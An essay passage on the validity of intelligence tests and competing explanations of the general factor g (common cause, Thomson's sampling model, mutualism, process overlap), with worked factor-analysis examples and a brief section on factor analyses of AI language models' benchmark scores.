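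For an intelligence test, convergent evidence is easy to get and sometimes weak. Scores on a new test full of vocabulary questions will correlate with scores on an old one, and the two tests may share a fault. Zhao describes a habit that makes this worse, which the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry calls data inertia. Organisations adapt an existing instrument because starting again is expensive, and later use the old instrument to check the new one. Discriminant evidence is harder to get, because scores on very different mental tests tend to correlate. Test designers therefore have to state in their theory how much overlap with, for example, reading speed is acceptable.

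Cronbach and Meehl disliked calling a test "valid" and preferred to estimate how much of the variation in its scores comes from the construct. Suppose a test of creativity correlates 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, and creativity is defined as independent of knowledge. The square of a correlation is the share of variation that two measures have in common, so at least 16% of the test's reliable variation is irrelevant to creativity. If the test also correlates 0.60 with success at a laboratory puzzle that requires invention, then 36% is a tentative minimum for the relevant share. The relevant share therefore seems to lie between 36% and 84%, a range that more studies could narrow.

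Their example about intelligence shows that the construct can change during the research. A psychologist builds a test from vocabulary, arithmetic, general information, finding similarities, reaction time, bisecting a line and telling two pinpricks apart. The first four parts correlate with one another, but the other three correlate with almost nothing, so he decides that intelligence is skill with words. This seems right when he finds that low scorers misread complicated directions and fall for bad arguments. Then someone devises a block-arranging task with instructions given in mime, and scores on it correlate closely with the first four parts. He has to give up the idea that intelligence is purely verbal, though he can keep the test.

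When a prediction fails, the test, the theory or the experiment may be at fault. A test's maker will naturally prefer to blame the theory. Cronbach and Meehl allowed test makers to revise the theory, but only if they then check the revised version on fresh data. They also accepted that anyone who rejects the theory must reject the validation that rests on it. For example, evidence that a test measures reasoning would not persuade Howard Gardner that it measures intelligence if he thinks intelligence includes music.

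The usual objection to construct validity is that hardly any constructs have the theory they need. According to Hathcoat, most people in the field agree that nobody has found such networks of laws in education or the social sciences. By 1980 Cronbach himself was complaining that a typical validation report had become "an unordered array of correlations" with no argument to connect them. Schimmack, in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, finds that few researchers follow the 1955 recommendations and concludes that the construct validity of many popular measures is unknown.

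Cronbach and Meehl had partly anticipated this. They admitted that psychology works with crude, half-explicit theories, but argued that even a vague network gives a construct whatever meaning it has. That seems right about meaning, but a vague network provides only a weak test. If the theory is only that intelligent children do better at school, correlations of 0.2 and 0.7 both confirm it.

### From the score to the decision

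Samuel Messick, an American psychologist who wrote the standard chapter on validity in 1989, treated all these kinds of evidence as part of a single concept. He defined validity as a judgement about how well evidence and theory support the conclusions people draw from scores and the actions they take. Strictly speaking, then, validity is a property of a particular interpretation or use of a test's scores, not of the test itself.

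Messick named two main threats to validity. One is construct underrepresentation, where the test leaves out part of what it should cover. The other is construct-irrelevant variance, where scores differ because of something other than the construct. *Evaluating test validity* (Shepard, 2016) gives examples of both. A reading test that covers phonics and vocabulary but not comprehension underrepresents reading. Scores on a computerised writing test vary for an irrelevant reason if some pupils have never used the software, and so do scores on a multiple-choice test for five-year-olds who can't yet fill in a small bubble with a pencil.

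Fixing one fault can easily cause the other. An intelligence test made only of pattern puzzles leaves out verbal reasoning. Adding word analogies would cover more of the construct, but a child who is still learning English will then lose marks because of limited English rather than weak reasoning.

Critics complained that Messick's view required researchers to collect evidence of every kind and gave them no way to tell when they had enough. Michael Kane, another validity theorist, responded by asking researchers to write out the argument that leads from a score to a decision and then check its most doubtful steps. Shepard describes his example of a college that uses an algebra test to place students in either calculus or a remedial course. The college has to assume that calculus requires algebra, that the test samples the right algebra, and that the remedial course teaches it. It also has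 to assume, though this is easy to overlook, that the high scorers would not have done better in calculus if they had taken the remedial course too. If everyone benefits from the remedial course, the scores are no reason to separate the students.

The same reasoning applies to the fast mathematics class. Suppose children with IQs around 120 gain 14 marks over the year in the fast class and 10 in the ordinary one, while children around 105 gain 6 in the fast class and 9 in the ordinary one. Sorting them by IQ then helps both groups. If the children around 105 would instead gain 12 marks in the fast class, the test would still predict who does best and so meet Guilford's standard, but the school would have no reason to keep those children out. The school can't tell these cases apart from the correlation between IQ and June marks, because nobody sees how a child would have done in the other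 class. To find out, it would have to place some children with similar scores in each class.

Kane's approach is now close to official. The 2014 edition of the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which three American professional bodies publish jointly, defines validity as how strongly theory and evidence support a particular interpretation of the scores for a particular use. The use matters because people often use scores in ways that the test makers never planned. *Educational Measurement Fifth Edition Chapter 17* (2026) mentions policymakers who have used college admission scores to judge how effective teachers are.

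If validity depends on use, a test can be valid for one purpose and not for another. In 1972, in *Larry P. v. Riles*, a federal court in California stopped schools from using IQ tests to place black pupils in classes for the "educable mentally retarded". The school district argued that black children scoring below 75 could not benefit from ordinary lessons. The court accepted claims of racial bias and of lasting harm to children wrongly placed in a dead-end curriculum. Shepard says the test might have been a valid measure of intelligence in some other setting, but was not valid for deciding who could benefit from an ordinary classroom. A National Research Council panel argued in 1982 that no test could be valid for placing children in special classes if the classes did not help them.

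Gregory Cizek, an American measurement specialist, thinks this confuses what a score means with whether anyone should act on it, two questions that need different evidence. A school might know exactly how intelligent its pupils are and still run a terrible special class. Shepard replies that giving "valid" a narrower meaning now would be a bait-and-switch, because testing experts have spent decades teaching courts and the public to hear it as "good enough for the purpose". In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), for instance, the US Supreme Court required employers' tests to "measure the person for the job and not the person in the abstract".

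Her reply is a strong reason to be careful with the word "valid" in public, and a publisher who prints it on a test manual should say what the test is valid for. But her reply does not show that Cizek's two questions are the same. If the special class is bad, the school should improve or close it, and changing the test would not help.

### An attribute that causes the score

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) challenged Messick and Kane most directly. In *The Concept of Validity*, they argue that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. The test's uses and consequences do not affect its validity. On this account, "this test measures intelligence" is a factual claim that may be true before anyone has evidence for it.

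Ramminger and Jacobs (2024), in *Primacy of theory?*, describe two absurd results that, according to Borsboom and his colleagues, follow from defining validity through correlations. First, any two attributes that correlated highly enough would have to be the same attribute. Second, if someone used a metre stick on rods that happened to be equally long, nobody could call the stick a valid measure of length, because a correlation can't be calculated when the lengths don't vary. On the causal account, the metre stick is valid because longer rods would have given larger readings.

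On this account, researchers should also spend less time collecting correlations with other tests and more time studying how the attribute produces the answers. For number-series questions, one theory might be that children hold several possible rules in mind and reject those that don't fit, and that more intelligent children can consider more rules at once. This theory predicts which questions will be hardest and what mistakes children will make, and psychologists can check both.

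A test can meet Kane's standard and fail Borsboom's. Suppose the school's experiment shows that children who score above 115 gain from the fast class, while the others gain more from the ordinary one. The school's use of the scores is then well supported. But if the scores come from a dozen separate skills, with no single attribute of intelligence behind them, the test does not measure intelligence, however well the school's sorting works. The next section takes up that possibility. Conversely, if intelligence exists and causes the scores, the test in *Larry P.* was valid in Borsboom's sense, even though the school was wrong to use it as it did.

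Even if intelligence explains why people's scores differ, it may not explain how any one person got their score. *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden) argues that models of how people differ support causal claims about those differences, but not about what goes on inside one person. *Latent Variable Realism in Psychometrics* (Hood, 2008) reaches a similar conclusion about the general factor, or *g*, a statistical summary of what mental tests have in common. So a model fitted to thousands of children might explain why some score higher than others without showing that intelligence made one child get 40 answers right.

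Scores also have many causes. Shepard asks whether we would call a test valid if its scores depended on both intelligence and practice with similar questions. In *Valid for What?*, Larroulet Philippi (2020) argues that the definition is either too strict or too loose. If it requires that all differences in intelligence, and nothing else, cause differences in scores, no test qualifies. A test with 60 questions can give only 61 different marks, so it misses small differences, and mood and motivation also affect the marks. If the definition requires only that some differences in intelligence cause some differences in scores, it admits far too much. Intelligence probably has a small effect on income, and income affects how often people travel, so a questionnaire about holidays would count as a valid intelligence test. An IQ test would also count as a valid measure of that day's air pollution,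 which slightly affects scores.

Borsboom and his colleagues can accept the second result. They say that a valid test need not be reliable, unbiased or good at prediction, so a holiday questionnaire could be valid and still be a very poor test. Larroulet Philippi doubts that anyone needs a word for validity in this sense. People use "valid" to approve a test, but under the new definition a critic who had shown that a test was biased would still have to call it valid.

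Borsboom and colleagues raised a further difficulty in *Validity and Truth*. They asked whether the sentence "IQ-scores measure intelligence" is true under three theories of measurement. The first requires numbers to mirror observable relations between people. The sentence is false under this theory, because two children can get the same IQ by answering different questions correctly. The second uses a "true score", the average a person would get if they could repeat the test endlessly. If intelligence is that average, the sentence is true, but so is the matching sentence about any other test. The third assumes that a hidden attribute lies behind the answers, and the sentence is true if scores rise with that attribute and depend systematically on nothing else. They concluded, to their surprise, that whether the sentence is true is not a purely factual question until someone has chosen what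 "measures" means.

### Valid for which purpose

One way out of Larroulet Philippi's dilemma is to set a middle standard, where a test is valid if the attribute is a strong enough cause of the scores. How strong is enough depends on what the test is used for. A test may be accurate enough to show that one region has more depression than another but too rough to judge whether a drug works.

Larroulet Philippi argues that replacing a yes-or-no verdict with degrees of validity also fails, because tests can be good in different ways. Suppose two quick tests for intellectual disability are given to 1,000 children, of whom 20 have the condition. Test A flags all 20, but also 196 of the 980 who don't have it. Test B flags 16 of the 20 and nobody else. Test A is better for a clinic deciding which children it can safely send home without a longer examination, because it misses none of the 20. But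 if a school is going to put the flagged children straight into a special class, B is better, because every child it flags has the condition.

A single measure of causal strength does not settle which test is more valid. Larroulet Philippi considers one such measure, the chance that a test flags a child with the condition minus the chance that it flags a child without it. This is 1.00 − 0.20 for test A and 0.80 − 0 for test B, so both come to 0.80. The tie results from a decision to count missed cases and false alarms equally, which neither the clinic nor the school would do.

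This argument is convincing about overall quality, but it leaves room for a more modest causal claim. A researcher doesn't need to choose a purpose to establish that both tests respond to the same condition. However, people who ask whether a test is valid usually want to know whether it is good enough, and nobody can judge that without a purpose.

### The applicants who dropped the humanities

American medical schools select students partly by the Medical College Admission Test (MCAT). Zhao discusses a case Shepard put forward in 1997, in which applicants take science courses instead of humanities to raise their MCAT scores, and the scores no longer identify the students most likely to succeed in medical school as a result. The question is whether the test has become less valid or only less useful.

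Zhao thinks both answers are awkward for anyone who regards validity as a match between scores and a real attribute. If validity has fallen, it is unclear how the students' choice of courses could have changed that match. If the test was never valid, its earlier success at picking good students was not evidence of validity, although nearly all validation relies on such evidence.

Whether the test is still valid depends on what its scores are supposed to show. If they are supposed to measure knowledge of science, the test is as valid as before, because the applicants who took extra chemistry know more chemistry and their scores rose for that reason. If they had only learned tricks for guessing the answers, the test would be less valid for this purpose too. The scores may instead be supposed to show who will be a better medical student. Suppose the correlation between scores and later success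 has dropped from 0.5 to 0.3. On the thin view, the test is now less valid for predicting success. On Kane's view, the argument for using the test relied on the assumption that applicants were not giving up other useful preparation to get their scores, and that assumption is no longer true.

On Borsboom's account, a test can become less valid, not just less useful, even if none of its questions change, because causes operate in particular circumstances. Larroulet Philippi points out that mercury stops responding to temperature once it freezes, and that researchers don't assume that an anxiety questionnaire validated in France will work in Chile. If aptitude for medicine used to be a major cause of differences in MCAT scores, and willingness to drop literature has now become one, then the causal relation has changed. The MCAT would then be a worse measure of aptitude than it was, though still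 a good science test.

A publisher has to validate an admission test more than once because applicants respond to it. The Association of American Medical Colleges, which owns the MCAT, studies these responses. Its *MCAT Validity Research* includes the question of whether more people will learn psychology, sociology and biochemistry to prepare for the current version, which would be a welcome change.

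### Usefulness first, existence later

Zhao argues more generally that researchers work in the wrong order. They usually assume that an attribute exists, build a test for it, and then try to show that the test measures it. Zhao would start by asking whether a test does what its users want. A company can find out whether a satisfaction survey helps it keep customers without first settling whether each customer has a definite amount of satisfaction. Once several tests have proved useful, researchers can look for a theory that explains why, and if the theory is powerful enough, they may conclude that the attributes in it exist.

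On this approach, the school could call its use of the IQ test valid without deciding whether intelligence is a real attribute. That is more cautious than inferring that intelligence must exist because the test works. Borsboom and the American psychologist Keith Markus have worried that dropping truth as a condition of validity means losing touch with reality. Zhao answers that the two sides are closer than they sound, since both accept a true theory when there is one and agree that a test should suit its purpose.

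Usefulness is harder to establish than Zhao assumes. Zhao expects little ambiguity about it because people nearly always design tests for a specific purpose. The college with the algebra test had a specific purpose, but it still needed to know how its high scorers would have done after a course they never took. Tests can also appear to work for bad reasons. If teachers know the children's IQs and mark the high scorers generously, the scores will predict the marks well.

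Users also need some idea of what a test measures before they can tell where else it will work. Cronbach and Meehl made this point about counsellors, who have to give advice about situations in which nobody has checked how scores correlate with outcomes. A medical school that knew only that MCAT scores had predicted success in the past would not have foreseen the trouble when applicants changed their courses. Users therefore need some theory quite early, though it can be provisional. A theory of intelligence first has to explain why children who do well on one mental test tend to do well on the others.

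## Why the tests correlate, and whether one thing explains it

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold, and few findings in their field are as dependable. Spearman found it across school subjects, and doc.surf's *g factor psychometrics* gives a more typical case, a table of eleven short tests of the kind that make up an adult IQ test. All 55 correlations between pairs of tests are positive, ranging from 0.14 between repeating digits and assembling a jigsaw to 0.72 between vocabulary and general knowledge.

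Children who read well are usually better at puzzles than other children. They could have been slightly worse, since a child who spends every afternoon reading has less time for puzzles.

Tests with similar content correlate more closely than tests with different content. John Carroll, an American psychologist who surveyed the research in 1993, concluded that abilities form a hierarchy (described in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer, 2026). Many narrow abilities are at the bottom. A few broad ones are above them, including fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems) and crystallised knowledge (what a person has learned). The general factor, *g*, is at the top. *Psychometric Network Analysis of the Hungarian WAIS* (Schmank, Goring and colleagues, 2019) uses this scheme to analyse a Hungarian IQ test for adults. It groups the test's 15 subtests under knowledge, reasoning, visuospatial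 ability, working memory and speed, with *g* above all five.

### Factor analysis with three tests

Researchers find these layers with factor analysis, which works out how few underlying dimensions could account for a set of correlations. With three tests, the calculation is simple enough to do by hand.

Suppose some children take tests of vocabulary, number series and block puzzles. Vocabulary correlates 0.56 with number series and 0.48 with blocks, and number series correlates 0.42 with blocks. In Spearman's model, each score has a part that comes from *g* and a part that belongs to that test alone, including luck. The correlation between a test and *g* is called the test's loading. If two tests have only *g* in common, the correlation between them is the product of their loadings. Calling the three loadings v, n and b,

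v × n = 0.56

v × b = 0.48

n × b = 0.42

Multiplying the first two equations and dividing by the third gives v² = 0.56 × 0.48 / 0.42 = 0.64, so v is 0.8. Then n is 0.56 / 0.8 = 0.7, and b is 0.48 / 0.8 = 0.6.

Squaring a test's loading gives the share of the variation in its scores that goes with *g*. Here the shares are 64%, 49% and 36%, which average about half. That is realistic, since Krakauer puts the usual figure for people at 40–60%. In the table of eleven tests, the loadings run from 0.48 to 0.83, and the average share is 48%.

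A fourth test is needed to show that the model is wrong, because three equations with three unknowns nearly always have a solution. Suppose the fourth test, repeating digits, correlates 0.40 with vocabulary. Its loading must then be 0.40 / 0.8 = 0.5, so it should correlate 0.35 with number series and 0.30 with blocks. If it correlates 0.55 with blocks instead, one factor is not enough, and the researcher has to add a narrower factor that those two tests share. Spearman made many such checks, and his school data passed fairly well. The loadings that doc.surf lists for classics and French are 0.958 and 0.882, which predict a correlation of 0.84 between the two subjects, and he observed 0.83. For mathematics and music, the prediction is 0.48, and he observed 0.51.

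### The same correlations from 10,000 causes

The correlations between children's test scores do not prove that one thing inside the children, which some have more of than others, produces all the scores. The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson had realised this by 1914, according to *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence* (Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn, 2009). In 1916 he published a demonstration, using dice, that a similar pattern of correlations can arise without any general factor. *A gaggle of g's* (Tredoux, 2025) sets out the mathematics of the mature version of his model.

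Imagine that the mind contains 10,000 small processes, which Thomson called bonds. A bond might be a gene, a piece of information or a habit of thought. Each person is strong in some bonds and weak in others, and strength in one doesn't predict strength in any other. Each test draws on a random selection of bonds, and a person's score is the sum of their strengths in that selection.

Suppose the vocabulary test draws on 64% of the 10,000 processes, number series on 49% and blocks on 36%. Because the selections are random, vocabulary and number series will share about 0.64 × 0.49 × 10,000 = 3,136 processes. The two scores correlate only because of these shared processes, and the correlation is the number shared divided by the square root of the product of the numbers each test uses.

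| Pair of tests | Processes each test uses | Processes shared | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary and number series | 6,400 and 4,900 | 3,136 | 3,136 / 5,600 = 0.56 |
| Vocabulary and blocks | 6,400 and 3,600 | 2,304 | 2,304 / 4,800 = 0.48 |
| Number series and blocks | 4,900 and 3,600 | 1,764 | 1,764 / 4,200 = 0.42 |

More simply, each correlation is the square root of the product of the two shares, so the first is √(0.64 × 0.49) = 0.56. All three correlations are the same as in the first example. A factor analysis would again give one general factor with loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, although this imaginary mind has no single general ability. Adding a fourth test wouldn't distinguish this mind from one with a general ability, because a test that draws on 25% of the processes would correlate 0.40, 0.35 and 0.30 with the others, as Spearman's model predicts.

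Raymond Cattell, a pupil of Spearman's, recalled feeling "something near panic" when he first understood this. In pursuing the idea, Thomson built a model with only twelve bonds that yielded 1,078,110 correlations, and he reported that all of them had been calculated.

Correlations alone therefore cannot show whether the tests have one common cause or thousands of overlapping ones. *Measuring mental capacity* fits a model of each kind to test scores and calls the two statistically indistinguishable, but says they imply radically different accounts of how the brain works. *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010) suggests that future work might distinguish them by using the full pattern of scores, not just the correlations.

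Tredoux sides with Spearman and thinks Thomson brought *g* back under another name. Any bond can help with any test, so the bonds are already "general intelligence sliced and diced into pieces". The shares of 64%, 49% and 36% are the squared loadings, which Thomson assumed. Tredoux also complains that Thomson never explained how a mind would divide a problem among thousands of bonds and combine the partial answers.

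The last complaint is fair, though nobody has explained how *g* helps people solve problems either. The first is partly an argument about words. If "general ability" means the sum of everything that helps with mental tests, Thomson's imaginary people have it. But two of them could have equally high totals and share few strengths, so a scientist who looked for a single thing in their brains that they both had a lot of would not find one.

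Arthur Jensen, in the United States, and Hans Eysenck, in Britain, raised evidence against the idea that tests correlate because they share processes. If that were the reason, a very narrow test should have a low loading on the general factor, but some narrow tests have high ones. Repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards should share many processes, yet the two correlate only modestly. Brain damage also sometimes destroys one ability and leaves the rest intact, which is odd if every ability uses a large random sample of the same processes. Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017), in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, are unsure how solid these findings are. The findings do seem to count against purely random sampling, but a theory in which tests share particular processes for particular reasons could accommodate them.

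### A common cause, an overlap or a network

Spearman thought that *g* was a kind of mental energy. On this view, tests correlate because people differ in how much of it they have, and those differences affect every test. Among people with equal *g*, the correlations would therefore disappear. Later supporters have proposed that *g* is processing speed, working memory, brain size or the efficiency of neurons. Jensen, its best-known modern defender, called it a biologically based variable but did not settle which one. There is good evidence that several of these matter for intelligence, but none is generally accepted as the source of *g*.

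In 2016, Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway proposed process overlap theory, a more specific version of Thomson's idea. It says that a test item uses some processes specific to its subject, such as knowing words or picturing shapes, and some executive processes, such as keeping attention on the task and ignoring distractions. Executive processes are useful almost everywhere, so very different tests share them. However, *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* argues that no single process is necessary for every item on every test, and that there is therefore no general ability.

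Frischkorn and von Bastian (2021), in *In Search of the Executive Cognitive Processes Proposed by Process-Overlap Theory*, explain that under the theory a strength can make up for a weakness within one subject, but one executive process can't make up for another. On an arithmetic problem told as a story, a child who is slow at multiplication may get by with quick addition, but if she forgets the question halfway through, neither skill will help her. Weak attention therefore lowers her marks on many different tests, and the marks correlate.

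A third explanation is that abilities start out unrelated and help each other grow. Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues (2006) call this mutualism in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, and illustrate it with lakes. Suppose ecologists measure the water quality, plants and fish in many lakes and find that lakes that do well on one measure do well on the rest. A factor analysis could then produce a general factor of lake quality. The ecologists would be unlikely to look for a single substance that good lakes contain more of, because they know that the parts of an ecosystem support one another. Similarly, a child with a better short-term memory can develop better strategies, which let her use her memory more efficiently.

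The model describes how quickly each ability grows:

dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ

Here xᵢ is the child's level in ability i, and dxᵢ/dt is its rate of growth. The first term is growth without help from other abilities. It is slow at first, then faster, and stops when the ability reaches Kᵢ, a limit that depends on the child's genes and surroundings. aᵢ sets how fast the ability grows. The second term adds up the help from all the other abilities, where Mᵢⱼ is how much ability j helps ability i.

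Growth stops when the right-hand side is zero, which happens when

xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼ

A child's final level in each ability is therefore her own limit for that ability plus the help she gets from the others. Suppose there are only two abilities, vocabulary and reasoning, and each adds half its level to the other. Anna's limits are 60 for vocabulary and 30 for reasoning. She ends at 100 and 80, since 60 + 0.5 × 80 = 100 and 30 + 0.5 × 100 = 80. Ben's limits are 30 and 30, and he ends at 60 and 60. Anna and Ben had the same limit for reasoning, but she ends up reasoning better because her higher vocabulary helped more.

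If the two limits vary independently and equally widely across a large group of children, their final vocabulary and reasoning will correlate 0.80. With help of only 0.2 in each direction, the correlation will be 0.38. Both correlations arise without any general ability in the calculation. Van der Maas and colleagues found that a larger network still produces a positive manifold with many links missing and some negative. In a 2017 paper, they add that if all the links are equally strong, the model implies exactly the same correlations as a single factor with equal loadings.

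### What the evidence rules out

*g* seems to depend little on which tests a publisher puts together, contrary to an old suspicion. In 2004 Wendy Johnson and her colleagues gave three different sets of tests to one group of people, extracted a general factor from each, and found that the three factors were completely correlated. *Still just 1 g* (2008) reported the same analysis for 500 Dutch seamen and five sets of tests, which included many tests of perception and dexterity and few verbal ones. The general factors correlated at least 0.95 with one another, except for correlations with the factor from Cattell's Culture Fair Test, the lowest of which was 0.77. That test consists of four very similar pattern tasks, so its general factor probably included some skill at patterns. *Are the General Factors From Different Child And Adolescent Intelligence Tests* (2013) also found strong correlations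 among the general factors of six tests for children.

These results are good evidence that broad sets of tests measure the same dimension. Thomson's model predicts them just as well as a common cause does, though they are often taken as evidence for a common cause. His formula applies to any two tests, whoever published them. If vocabulary in one set draws on 64% of the processes and mazes in another set draw on 25%, they will correlate 0.40, and a single factor will fit both sets together.

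The general factor depends more on who takes the tests, as factor analyses of AI language models show unusually clearly. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), one factor accounted for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten standard tests. Krakauer found that the largest component accounted for 92% of the variation on four tests among models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64% among those from late 2024 onwards, when companies had begun to release models specialised for reasoning. The first group had only eight models and the second only four, so the drop is suggestive at best. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2025), Kearns found that the dominant factor seemed to largely reflect model size, since bigger models did better at almost everything. Similarly, testing five-year-olds and fifteen-year-olds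 together would produce a large general factor that mostly reflected age. The Dutch seamen were all nearly the same age, so age can't explain their results.

Researchers can decide between the explanations only by seeing whether a change in one ability affects the others. Suppose a school improves children's vocabulary and changes nothing else in its teaching. If *g* is a common cause, the children's reasoning should not improve. Under mutualism, it should improve at least a little. Under process overlap, it should improve only if the lessons trained something that reasoning also uses. Van der Maas and colleagues concede that training one ability usually gives weak benefits, mainly to related abilities. This is compatible with their model because the model needs only weak links between abilities, but that also makes it harder to refute.

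Research on schooling doesn't settle whether *g* is a common cause of test performance. According to *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span*, current evidence suggests that education does not directly raise *g*, if *g* is a common cause. But we would expect the same evidence if *g* were only a result of narrower abilities, because there would then be nothing for education to raise directly.

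Another approach is to test people twice and see who improves. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* (Kievit, Lindenberger and colleagues, 2017) reports on 785 people aged 14 to 25 who took tests of vocabulary and pattern puzzles, 566 of whom were retested about a year and a half later. People with larger vocabularies gained more in reasoning, and better reasoners gained more in vocabulary. The researchers compared mutualism with a common-cause model and with Cattell's investment theory, in which reasoning helps people acquire knowledge but not the reverse. By their calculation, mutualism was about 20 million times as likely as the others to be the best model. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children* (Kievit, Hofman and Nation, 2019) reports the same pattern in 227 children aged six to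 eight.

In *Dangers of including outcome at baseline as a covariate* (2023), Sorjonen, Ingre and colleagues argue that the 2017 result is probably a statistical illusion. Suppose two teenagers both get 29 on the reasoning test, but one has a large vocabulary and the other a small one. Because the two abilities go together, the first probably reasons better than 29 suggests and had a bad day, while the second had a lucky one. Next time both will tend to score closer to their usual level, an effect called regression to the mean. The teenager with the large vocabulary will then seem to have gained more, even if neither has changed.

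Sorjonen and colleagues checked this by reanalysing the same data backwards in time. If a large vocabulary speeds up the growth of reasoning, the effect should change sign when the second test is treated as the first. It was weak but still positive. When they stopped adjusting for people's first score on the ability in question, vocabulary and reasoning had almost no effect on each other's growth.

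The dispute continued in 2026, when a Chinese team reported that reasoning and associative learning, the ability to form connections between pieces of information, strengthen each other in primary-school children. Sorjonen, Melin and Melin (2026), in *Inconclusive mutually reinforcing effects between associative learning and fluid intelligence*, could not get the data, so they simulated data with the same correlations and analysed it in five ways. Only the results from the original method suggested that either ability boosts the other's growth. One model with no direct effects between the two abilities fitted the simulated data extremely well.

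These criticisms remove much of the support for mutualism without adding any for *g*. In the 2017 study, the teenagers' average scores rose only from 29.0 to 29.6 in reasoning and from 58.6 to 59.0 in vocabulary, so there was little growth for either theory to explain. Younger children are a better test, but the same statistical objection may apply to the study of six- to eight-year-olds. The Australian psychologist Gilles Gignac made another argument against mutualism. If it were right, he argued, abilities would start out unrelated and become more closely correlated, but the general factor seems about as strong at three as later in childhood. Van der Maas and Kees-Jan Kan have replied that his main premise is mistaken.

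A direct test of process overlap theory also gave discouraging results. Frischkorn and von Bastian analysed 237 young adults' scores on four reasoning tests and twelve tasks designed to show executive processes. In one kind of task, people named the ink colour of a printed colour word, and the extra time they took when the word and ink conflicted was meant to show how well they ignore distractions. People who were faster in general did reason somewhat better, with correlations of 0.17 to 0.36 in size. The executive processes were only weakly and inconsistently related to reasoning, with correlations of no more than 0.22 in size. Such differences in reaction time are hard to measure well, and most participants were well educated, so the theory may survive, but its supporters still have to identify which processes overlap.

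### A thermometer or a share index

If someone uses five cheap thermometers to measure each of several rooms, their readings will correlate, and a factor analysis will find one factor. That factor is temperature, which exists independently of the thermometers and causes their readings. An index of thirty companies' share prices may also be very informative, but it does not cause any company's price to rise. Spearman's *g* is supposed to be like temperature in a common-cause model, and more like the share index under mutualism or process overlap.

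In *Intelligence Is What the Intelligence Test Measures. Seriously* (2014), van der Maas and two colleagues work out what would follow if *g* were an index, like a health score. A doctor can combine blood pressure, lung capacity and eyesight into such a score, but nobody expects to find the gene for health or the part of the body where it is located. Looking for the gene or brain area for *g* would be equally fruitless, though working memory or some other component might well have a definite basis in the brain.

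The choice of tests would also matter more. Any good thermometer can replace another without changing what is measured, and adding more of them makes the estimate of temperature more accurate. But an index of thirty companies that drops the banks and adds software firms becomes a different index. Replacing vocabulary with spatial puzzles would likewise change what an IQ means, even if the old and new scores correlated highly. Test makers could choose tests for their predictive value, or because society had come to care more about some ability, such as computational thinking. Van der Maas and his colleagues even suggest that the index could include the number of books a person owns, if books help abilities grow.

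They conclude that it is doubtful whether an index "measures" anything, since there is no separate attribute called intelligence behind the scores. Anyone who still wants to use the word must agree with Boring that intelligence is whatever IQ tests measure. The causal account of validity leads to a similar conclusion, because it requires an attribute that produces the scores.

Like Boring's definition, their conclusion leaves open which tests belong in the index. A stock index of thirty companies at least has an agreed purpose, which is to show how the market is doing. If IQ is an index too, the argument about what intelligence is becomes an argument about what the index is for. That may be progress, since people can discuss a purpose openly, but a child's score of 115 would then describe her performance without explaining it. Saying that she learns quickly because she has a high IQ would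 be like saying that share prices rose because the index went up.

### Gould's charge

The American palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould accused psychologists of this confusion in *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981), probably the best-known attack on intelligence testing. Gould argued that *g* is a reified construct, as doc.surf puts it, meaning an abstraction treated as a thing. In his view, researchers calculated a factor from a table of correlations, gave it a name and then began to speak as if it were an object in the head. He added that the same correlations can be described using several separate factors and no general one, as the American psychologist Louis Thurstone had done.

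A defender of *g* can rightly answer that scientists often infer an unseen cause from a pattern in their results. Astronomers inferred that Neptune existed from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, and they were not reifying anything. But they then observed Neptune with a telescope, and nobody has yet made a comparable observation of *g*.

Thurstone's factors support Gould's argument less than they seem to. When the analysis allows the factors to correlate, they correlate positively, so a general factor reappears one level up. This is how Carroll got his hierarchy. The general factors from different sets of tests also agree closely, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that *g* is just an artefact of one researcher's calculations.

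Separating two claims resolves some of the disagreement. Even van der Maas and colleagues accept the well-established claim that *g* is a statistical summary of test scores, but the claim that it is a single property of minds or brains is a hypothesis. Researchers sometimes mix the two. Van der Maas and colleagues point out that Jensen, who generally wrote of *g* as a cause, argued elsewhere that it might not correspond to any single process. Gould was right that factor analysis can't prove the second claim from the first. But thermometer readings would also produce a factor, and temperature is a real property, so the second claim could still be true.

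### Two equally good sets of scores

Factor analysis determines the tests' loadings on *g*, but not how much *g* a particular person has. Many different sets of *g* scores fit the same test results perfectly.

To see why, split each person's *g* into the part that their test results predict and a remainder that the tests say nothing about. Let R² be the share of the variation in *g* that the tests predict, for instance 0.8. The remainder then accounts for 0.2. Now make a second set of scores by keeping everyone's predicted part and reversing the sign of their remainder, so that anyone who was slightly above their prediction is now slightly below it by the same amount. The remainder was unrelated to every test, so reversing it changes none of the correlations between *g* and the tests. Both sets fit equally well, and the correlation between them is

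R² − (1 − R²) = 2R² − 1 = 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6.

On an IQ-type scale, a typical remainder would be 15 × √0.2, or about 7 points. A child whose tests predict a *g* of 112 could score 119 in one set and 105 in the other, and the data give no reason to prefer either. For the three tests in the first example, R² is about 0.77, so the correlation between two sets of scores could be only slightly above 0.5.

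Longer tests reduce the problem. If R² rises to 0.95, the lowest possible correlation rises to 0.90. The problem also matters less to people who think *g* is a real property they will one day identify by other means, because they believe only one set of scores is correct, even if they can't yet tell which. It is more serious for anyone who says *g* is simply whatever the factor analysis finds, since the analysis doesn't find one definite number for each person. The problem doesn't arise if *g* is an index, because a weighted sum of test marks is a definite number, but an index doesn't explain why the tests correlate.

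### Looking in the brain

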